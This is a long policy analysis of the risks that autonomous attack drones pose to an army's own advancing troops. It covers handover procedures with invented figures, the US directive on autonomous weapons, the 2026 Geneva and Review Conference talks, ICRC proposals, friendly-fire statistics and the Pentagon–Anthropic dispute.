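The following example uses invented numbers. A brigade sends 40 single-use drones against a treeline that its infantry is to occupy the same morning. Each drone has a timer that disarms it 45 minutes after launch and enough battery to fly for at most an hour.

| Time | Step | What the brigade needs |
|---|---|---|
| 04:00–04:30 | Crews launch the drones | A log with the number and launch time of each drone |
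| 04:30 | Last launch | An order against later launches that reaches every crew |
| 05:15 | The last timer runs out | Timers that work |
| 05:40 | The margin ends | Troops who are still outside the area |
| 05:40–06:10 | Staff account for each drone | Observation of the strikes, or reports from the drones |
| 06:10–06:55 | Engineers and piloted drones check the route | A known route and enough light |
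| 07:00 | The infantry enters | One officer who can give or withhold the order |

The margin covers a drone that keeps flying after its timer fails. Its battery would run out by 05:30, and the brigade adds ten minutes for errors in the log. The staff also have to count the drones, because the margin does not cover one that has landed with its camera running.

Suppose they match 30 drones to explosions and receive a final message from seven others that have disarmed themselves. The remaining three are silent, and the engineers find the wrecks of two. The last drone could be broken, or it could be watching the path for several more hours. The commander can wait, choose a route out of its reach, or send an unmanned vehicle up the path to draw an attack. If nothing attacks the vehicle, that is only mildly reassuring, because the software may not have recognised the vehicle as a target.

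The whole procedure takes two and a half hours from the last launch, and the timers account for only 45 minutes. If the enemy can bring up reserves in one hour, the brigade may lose the treeline by following every step of the handover, so its commander will be under pressure to skip some.

Suppose he sees the enemy pulling out and sends the infantry in at 05:00. Crews launched the drones at even intervals, so 20 took off after 04:15 and are still within their time limit. If half of those have already struck, ten are live. With the inputs from the earlier formula (an even chance of an encounter, a 5% chance of an attack and a 40% chance of casualties), the expected number of harmful attacks is 0.1, or one for every ten such entries. If the enemy has raised the chance of an attack to 80%, the figure is 1.6. A stop order that reaches eight of the ten drones would cut these figures to 0.02 and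 0.32, but an enemy able to interfere with the drones' recognition may well be jamming the stop order too.

A unit that strays is harder to protect. A company from the neighbouring brigade gets lost in smoke and strays 400 metres into the search area at 05:05. At walking pace this takes less than five minutes, probably less time than either headquarters needs to notice. The plan protects only people who know about it, so the company is in danger even though the timers are working, the log is accurate and nobody has broken the plan. Unless a beacon or a stop order gets through, the company's safety depends on whether the software recognises its soldiers as friends. The brigade could have lowered this risk by telling its neighbours the area and the times.

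An accurate count should reveal a drone whose timer has failed. If two drones hit the same truck but observers see only one blast, the staff waste time searching for a drone that no longer exists. Counting a surviving drone as spent is worse. If observers mistake the explosion of an enemy shell for drone 23, the list shows all 40 drones as spent, while drone 23 may still be in a ditch beside the path with its camera on. The staff should therefore count a drone as spent only when evidence ties that particular drone to a strike or a wreck.

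A link makes this easier, because a drone can send its number just before it hits. In a demonstration for the Swedish Air Force that Tom's Hardware describes, Scaleout cut the connection to one computer in its network. The computer kept working and saved its detections. When the connection returned, it signalled that it was still running, then sent them. Stored records are less useful with a single-use drone, which can't send them if it explodes out of contact. With drones like the late V2U, the staff would have to match all 40 by watching the treeline.

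## What military and international rules require

An army will follow a slow handover procedure like this one only if its own rules require it or its officers insist on it. The law of war protects civilians, and soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but it largely leaves each army to decide how much danger its weapons may pose to its own fighting troops. Their protection comes mainly from national policy, and the American policy is among the most detailed published.

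### Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force in December 2026. The presidential memorandum of June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a news-agency report, notes that no new version had come out by late September, and none seems to have been made public since. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is going ahead with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command. The command, which is to supply the weapons, may therefore be set up before the new rules for them are issued.

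The Department of Defense does not ban autonomous weapons, but its directive on them requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. It also has no separate rule for friendly troops, but its requirements to prevent unintended engagements cover fratricide.

The department must test whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who try plausible countermeasures. In principle that includes spoofing, decoys and copied markings, but the army's own people play the enemy and can only try the tricks they know. If developers later change the weapon, testers must confirm that its critical safety features still work. That would be a heavy burden at the pace drones are changing in Ukraine.

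The directive also limits how long and over what area a weapon may attack, but it sets no fixed figures. The department must have sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander intends a munition to search a valley for nine hours, and his own infantry gets there after three. If the munition attacks them in the fourth hour, it is still within the intended time and area. The directive aims to prevent such unintended engagements, but the limit on time and area would not stop this one. The limit protects advancing troops only if the commander took them into account when he set it. A munition without a communications link also cannot get further input from an operator, so it could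 only end its attack, which does not necessarily make the warhead safe.

To guard against interference, the directive calls for safety devices, cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm a failure could do. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and controls that show its status. Operators of a drone without a radio could check its status and switch its functions only until launch.

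### Senior review and the weapons that escape it

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, whether the design limits the probability and consequences of unintended engagements and loss of control. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military needs, which would arise regularly in a long war.

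Some weapons do not need the senior review at all:

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. If one is on an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link, it must not go on to select new targets by itself.
- Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets, not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are exempt, again only against equipment.
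- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming, are exempt too.

The exemption for defending bases probably covers Patriot's automatic mode, although Patriot batteries killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption exists because these defenses must react quickly, but that need does not make them any better at identifying targets.

A drone that hunts soldiers or vehicles on enemy ground fits none of these exemptions. Its developers could avoid the review by presenting it as semi-autonomous, but that label is accurate only if somebody has selected a specific group of targets. Tan warns that confusing the categories can lead to "dangerous oversights in deployment".

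The directive does not cover mines or unexploded ordnance, so it might no longer apply to a drone that has crashed with a live warhead, even if infantry are about to reach the crash site.

American doctrine is moving towards less human involvement in individual attacks. Officials revised the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text envisions systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

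Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing what to hit, but he says people must first be confident that it will deliver "violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). When troops are advancing, a commander must specify when as well as where the weapon may strike, because a treeline he wants to hit at six may hold his own soldiers at seven.

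### Ukraine, Britain, Russia and China

Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly forbids leaving the final attack decision to software, though there has reportedly been talk of relaxing the ban. The ban protects Ukrainian infantry best while a pilot can see what the drone is about to hit. Once jamming cuts the video feed, the pilot's earlier choice of target may be the only human control left.

In diplomacy, Kyiv has leaned towards regulation. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept an international protocol on these weapons. A country can want binding rules for everyone and, without contradiction, loosen its own while its enemy has none, but its soldiers would be exposed to the looser rules in the meantime.

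Britain debated a similar change in mid-2026, when it considered dropping the requirement that a person choose each target. A person who looks at every target may notice that one is a British vehicle. If the requirement were dropped, the commander would have to judge before launch whether any friendly unit could enter the area during the search, as a Harpy crew does. The weapon would then work under jamming and need fewer operators. At a September meeting in Geneva, the British delegate discussed the next round of international talks but not Britain's own weapons, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

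Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that Moscow saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions. He called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. Under that approach, Russia alone would judge whether its form of control protected its own infantry.

China's brief statement supported further rules and asked for a mandate that every party could accept. Since 2022 China has distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from the rest. The unacceptable ones are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, a drone with a working stop command would not count as unacceptable, even if the enemy was jamming that command when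 friendly troops arrived.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons, though its Amended Protocol II requires armies to record mines delivered from a distance. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus as a non-binding text on the night of 4 September 2026.

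For years the talks had lacked even a shared definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Premier* noted. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The chair explained at the session on 4 September that the final wording depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for, according to a United Nations transcript that software produced from the audio.

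The chair also made nearly the same distinction as the American directive between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets whose members the system finds. A state that accepted this reading could not exempt a drone that hunts for any tank in a valley by calling those tanks a "group".

The agreed text still requires human control and judgement for compliance with the law and restricts systems that cannot comply. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and others insisted on cutting references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also now refers only to humanitarian law (the law of war) rather than to all international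 law.

IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the final day, and that they also removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed session. A week later, Austria publicly complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. This supports the reported timing, but not every detail.

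The deletions from the Geneva text matter to soldiers as well as civilians. A person reviewing a target might have recognised a friendly vehicle. Traceability would have helped an army find out why a weapon had attacked its own side, and whether others of the same type were about to do so. The United States keeps some of these safeguards for its own weapons, because the directive ties AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles, which include reliability and traceability. American soldiers fighting beside an ally cannot count on the ally's weapons meeting the same standard, which the Geneva text no longer includes.

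Even the agreed wording is not binding. In the session on 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that control need not mean constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Under that interpretation, a drone that attacks within limits set before launch could count as controlled.

### The November Review Conference

In November the convention's parties had to decide what to do with the text. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. At the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

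The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of the 21st. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that Russia's objections over procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the parties finally gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

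The group now has to draft something, not just hold another round of discussion. But an instrument that may arrive in 2028 and may not be binding will not protect troops who advance in 2027.

### Limits written to protect civilians

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has asked for stricter rules since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies use them. It also proposes a requirement that people be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time.

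The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) concentrates on what autonomous weapons may target. It proposes a ban on weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or programmed to look for them. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That restriction was in the December 2025 draft but not in the July 2026 draft.

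These limits would protect only some friendly troops. The table assumes that the software recognises each kind of object correctly but cannot tell which army the object belongs to.

| Friendly unit in the search area | No limit on targets | People excluded | People excluded, only objects military by nature allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry on foot | May be attacked | Not a target | Not a target |
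| Civilian pickup carrying ammunition | May be attacked | May be attacked | Not a target |
| Tank | May be attacked | May be attacked | May be attacked |

A ban on targeting people would help infantry most. It would have ruled out the attack near Bakhmut as Kokhanovskyy described it. But infantry could still die if the weapon attacked a tank beside them or a troop carrier they were riding in.

The ICRC supports the restriction to military objects with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank remains a military object, so it is a safer target for a weapon that searches for hours. Friendly troops who capture a tank are still at risk, though. If Ukrainian soldiers capture a Russian tank at nine, a drone with an old target list will still identify it as Russian at ten.

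Limits on how long a weapon may operate can help every kind of unit. A Harpy NG that begins a nine-hour search at 06:00 would overlap for six hours with troops who arrive at 09:00. A four-hour limit would cut the overlap to one hour, and a two-hour limit would remove it. But a limit written to protect civilians might allow hours of searching over a village that everyone has left, even if infantry will enter it that afternoon. The limit also has to cover any time a drone spends waiting on the ground.

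Limits on area have a similar weakness. A smaller search area exposes fewer friendly units and is easier to mark on a map and keep clear. But rules that steer the weapons away from civilians would tend to steer them towards trenches and abandoned treelines that the infantry has orders to take, and would allow them to stay there for as long as they are active.

Human supervision would help protect both civilians and friendly troops if the link works and the supervisor knows where they are. An operator can spare a farmer by recognising him on screen, but may need a current report to know that muddy soldiers in a trench are friendly. The ICRC's proposed limits would not require the launching unit to tell a neighbouring brigade where the weapons are searching or when they will stop.

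## The case for and against deployment ahead of friendly troops

The rules leave much of this decision to the army. Before it sends autonomous weapons onto ground that its infantry will enter, it has to judge whether the weapons would save more of its soldiers than they would endanger.

### Why an army might send them

The defenders of a trench or village have had time to choose firing positions and lay mines, so the soldiers who approach first take the greatest risk. If drones go first and kill the machine-gun crews or drive them into cellars, fewer people will be shooting when the infantry crosses. Lewis counts force protection, which means keeping one's own soldiers from harm, among the benefits of autonomy. Anthropic refuses to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, but even its chief executive accepts part of this argument. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our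 discussions with the Department of War*, writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

But the infantry then has to cross the same ground, where a drone that has not yet struck may remain. A piloted drone could also go first, with less danger to the troops who follow, so the argument supports autonomy only where pilots cannot do the job.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts drones off from their operators. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes drones there as increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming does this. But a person can still choose the target if they do so before the link fails, as happened in the Ukrainian tank strike of November 2025. A drone has to choose for itself only if the jamming begins before its operator can see a target, or if the army has more drones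 than operators.

Armies also endanger their own troops with artillery, mines and cluster bomblets, and accept the risk because these weapons also protect those troops. The US Army made this argument for its cluster rockets after the Gulf War. By that standard, a drone whose battery runs out within an hour looks better than a mine that stays live for 15 days. It compares less well with an ordinary shell, which usually harms nobody if it lands in an empty field, because the drone would keep searching.

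Some officials worry most about what the enemy will do. During Britain's debate over whether humans should still select targets, one defence official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each attack. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

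The enemy's use of these weapons does not make an army's own drones any better at recognising its infantry, though an army that refuses such weapons may lose ground to one that uses them. If Russia sends V2Us ahead of its assaults, Russian soldiers also risk being attacked by their own drones, and Ukraine might gain more by exploiting that risk than by copying the tactic.

### Would an army field weapons it cannot control?

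Armies have reason to be cautious because a mistake could harm their own soldiers. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a contribution to a Red Cross conference, holds that on the battlefield "no organisation wants uncontrollable autonomous systems" that it does not understand. If self-interest is enough, friendly troops need no treaty to protect them, since officers would soon reject any weapon that killed their soldiers.

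Some evidence supports this, such as the Pentagon's decision not to field the LOCAAS search munition and some commanders' reluctance to fire cluster munitions in 1991. But Conroy also regrets a "lack of investment and interest in control mechanisms", so she does not seem to think that wanting control is enough to get it.

An army that is losing may use a weapon it controls poorly in order to save its soldiers. Suppose a battalion expects 50 casualties in a night attack without autonomous drones. With them, it expects 25, of which the enemy would cause 20 and the drones five, so using the drones is reasonable. An army acting in its own interest would reject only weapons that it believes will harm more of its soldiers than they save. But the estimate of five may be a guess that a commander made in a few minutes while under attack.

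This pressure could soon apply to many more weapons. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), McAuliffe considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years. She worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely. Her concern is mainly for civilians, but there would also be no operator checking for friendly soldiers.

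The people who choose the weapons are rarely the troops who walk in front of them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the GAO, which surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

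The survey shows that a military with strong reasons to want control can still leave most of the relevant jobs empty. It does not show that the Pentagon is fielding weapons it cannot control, because some of the projects were at an early stage, not all of them were weapons, and the principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction.

An army's self-interest also cannot protect it from a weakness it does not know about. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter by two officials who promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. This should weed out weapons that fail often and visibly. But if the enemy has found a weakness in a weapon and is waiting for the infantry's advance to exploit it, the weapon will perform well until then, and the Pentagon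 will buy more of it.

Weapons that keep learning after deployment would make this harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that an enemy could use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what such a weapon observes, and so create a weakness that did not exist when testers approved the weapon. Most AI systems do not learn after deployment, and neither the Bakhmut test nor the Zaporizhzhia strike is known to have involved one that does.

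### Why soldiers might not want to follow them

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that software cannot replace a soldier's judgement in close combat. Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, points out that a figure in a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. A soldier infers the person's intent from the context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos does not think more data or computing power will enable software to judge intent as a soldier does.

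Lewis answers that a weapon's ability to discriminate depends on where an army uses it. A system may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner and still fail to tell an insurgent from a villager with a gun. In that case, the army should certify it only for use against missiles. This is a good answer for air defence, but it offers little reassurance to infantry attacking a village, one of the hardest settings for identification.

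Ramos's argument is also stronger for civilians than for friendly troops, because an army can give a drone its own soldiers' markings, codes and positions, while nobody can tell it what villagers intend. These identifiers may fail in mud, under jamming or when an enemy copies them, but these are practical problems that better equipment could reduce.

A deceived weapon may also give no sign that anything is wrong. Amodei doubts that fully autonomous weapons can show the "critical judgment" of trained troops. But people can be wrong without noticing too. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, Ramos had radio intercepts of an approaching enemy, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

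Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He wants it to inform a person's decision, not replace it. He learned of the error from a panicked radio call, a protection that an autonomous drone without a link lacks.

Soldiers who do not trust the weapons may advance slowly or refuse to advance. There is no well-known case of troops refusing to advance because of their own side's autonomous weapons, so the evidence for this objection is indirect. Lewis reports that in Iraq and Afghanistan some units chose familiar but less capable weapons over new ones, or did without. He also notes that people forgive other people's breaches of trust more readily than a machine's. A weapon may therefore have to cause less fratricide than soldiers do before soldiers will accept it.

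Lewis cites a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 73% of active-duty personnel opposed fully autonomous weapons. The survey probably included few active-duty personnel, and he warns that opinions of new technology can change quickly. Training may help soldiers to trust autonomous weapons. Lewis found that the US Army helped users to trust new systems when it began familiarising units with them before deployment. He wants soldiers to trust a weapon only as far as its abilities justify.

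Even troops who are willing to enter may have to wait until it is safe, and if the enemy returns first, the attack has gained nothing. This objection applies only to ground the army wants to occupy. An army trying to stop an enemy advance may be content if nobody can enter the area.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's answer

The danger to an army's own troops became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Amodei wrote that the company would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk".

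He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy", but refused because he considered current frontier models unreliable and safeguards lacking. By his account, Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already written that the military did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", and that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, responded to Amodei's statement by accusing him of trying to control the US military. Michael also called him a liar, according to *The Pentagon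 brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026).

These replies are about who should decide, and the Pentagon has a serious case there, since a supplier does not answer to voters for the conduct of a war. But they do not address whether the models are reliable enough. Amodei's statement does not settle that either, because it gives no error rates. It also concerns frontier models, not the narrower image-recognition software in today's attack drones.

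Nolan notes that the dispute could rest on what each side means by "autonomous", so the two sides may disagree less about weapons than their language suggests. For example, a crew that launches a Harpy is involved in the attack, even though nobody selects the radar it hits.

The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different rule by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November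 the government urged the judges to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The appeals judges ruled on what the company had done to restrict its models, which does not settle whether those models could safely control a weapon near American troops.

### How often people attack their own side

People also kill soldiers on their own side, and the rate depends heavily on what one counts. The 1991 rows below use the American services' records as GAO reported them, and the 2003 row uses CNA's count.

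| War and group of American casualties | From own side's weapons | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, all recorded casualties | 59 | 1,364 | 4% |
| 1991, casualties from enemy ground fire, Scuds or friendly fire | 59 | 346 | 17% |
| 1991, deaths from those same causes | 18 | 71 | 25% |
| 1991, those casualties plus the ones from American bomblets | 139 | 426 | 33% |
| 2003, major combat phase | 19 | 109 | 17% |

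These percentages give friendly fire's share of casualties. They are not error rates, because they don't count the times soldiers met friendly troops and held their fire. The share also rises if the enemy does less harm. Suppose the enemy causes 16 casualties and friendly fire causes four in an assault without autonomous weapons, while each causes four in the same assault with them. Friendly fire's share rises from 20% to 50%, although total casualties fall from 20 to eight.

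Lewis discusses a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that an autonomous weapon should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Simpson and Müller think it is unethical for an army to protect itself by shifting risk onto civilians. This objection is weaker when the risk falls on soldiers of the same army, because the company that the drones protect is usually the one they endanger. It still applies to a neighbouring company that strays into the area and bears the risk without the benefit.

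No army is known to have published a fair comparison of similar assaults with and without autonomous weapons. Such a comparison would count all casualties among the attackers, whoever caused them. It would also record how often friendly troops came within reach of the weapons, how hard the enemy tried to deceive the weapons, and how long the attackers waited before advancing. It should show how losses varied between assaults, because a low average could hide a small chance of mass fratricide. The assaults without autonomous weapons should include piloted drones and artillery, since a commander seldom has to choose between autonomous weapons and no support at all.

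### Four middle positions in one assault

An army could allow these weapons but limit where they operate, what they attack, how long they stay live or who approves the attack. An invented example shows what the army would give up with each limit.

A company of 100 soldiers has to take a village from 40 enemy soldiers who have two armoured vehicles. The attackers must cross 800 metres of open field, which takes ten minutes on foot. Jamming blocks radio links within 500 metres of the village, and enemy reserves can arrive 90 minutes after the attack begins. If artillery is the only support, the commander expects 20 casualties.

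He could send 30 drones that attack any soldier or vehicle in the village and can land and wait for hours. Suppose they reduce casualties from enemy fire to eight, and six drones are still live when the company enters. With the inputs used earlier, the expected number of harmful attacks is 0.06, or 0.96 if the enemy has raised the chance of misidentification to 80%. If each harmful attack kills or wounds three soldiers, the higher figure would add about three casualties, for a total of 11.

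On those numbers the drones are worth sending even if the enemy interferes. But if they prevent only two casualties from enemy fire instead of 12, the company suffers about 21 casualties in total with interference, more than it would without the drones. Whether to send them depends as much on how many soldiers they save as on how many they harm. If the commander waits until he is sure that every drone is spent, the reserves may arrive first.

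**Only at sea or deep behind the front.** Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, although the Patriot shootdowns show that the air can be difficult too. On land, an army could confine them to areas that its troops will not reach that day. In this example, they could attack the reserves on a road 15 kilometres behind the village. That might give the company three hours to secure the village instead of 90 minutes, with almost no danger from the weapons unless spoofing diverted one. The company would still have to cross the field with only artillery support.

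**The drones could be limited to attacking vehicles or radars**, broadly in line with the ICRC's proposals. They could destroy the two armoured vehicles but would leave the machine guns and the 40 soldiers. They would not target the attacking troops on foot, but those troops' own carriers would have to stay back until the drones were used up, and the wounded might wait longer for evacuation.

One option is to use only short-lived munitions ahead of friendly troops. Suppose the drones cannot land and wait, and they disarm themselves 15 minutes after launch. If crews launch them all at 06:00, the company can start across the field at 06:10 and reach the village at 06:20, with the reserves still 70 minutes away. For the first five minutes of the crossing, the soldiers rely on the drones to stay inside a boundary at the edge of the village. In the last five minutes, surviving defenders can return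 to their windows, so artillery has to keep them down until the company is close.

**One option is to deploy the weapons only if a person approves each attack.** Ukraine's official rule is of this kind. For example, a radio-controlled drone might lose its link 500 metres from its target. At that distance, the camera described earlier shows a standing soldier about six pixels tall. The operator could select an armoured vehicle or a building with a machine gun in it, but could hardly tell whose soldier was standing outside. At 15 metres per second, the drone needs about 33 seconds to arrive, and a soldier on foot covers some 45 metres in that time. Nobody can correct the drone for half a minute, instead of several hours. A fibre-optic cable would let the operator watch until impact.

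Hoskins calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the AI. The Patriot crews are evidence for his view. His objection is weaker if the operator in the village attack chooses the targets himself, using a current map of the company's position, than if he approves a list that software has ranked.

The commander could also combine the limits by having operators select every target in the village while autonomous drones attack the reserves on the road. He would need enough operators for the village, and someone would have to warn the autonomous drones' crews if the company continued down the road.
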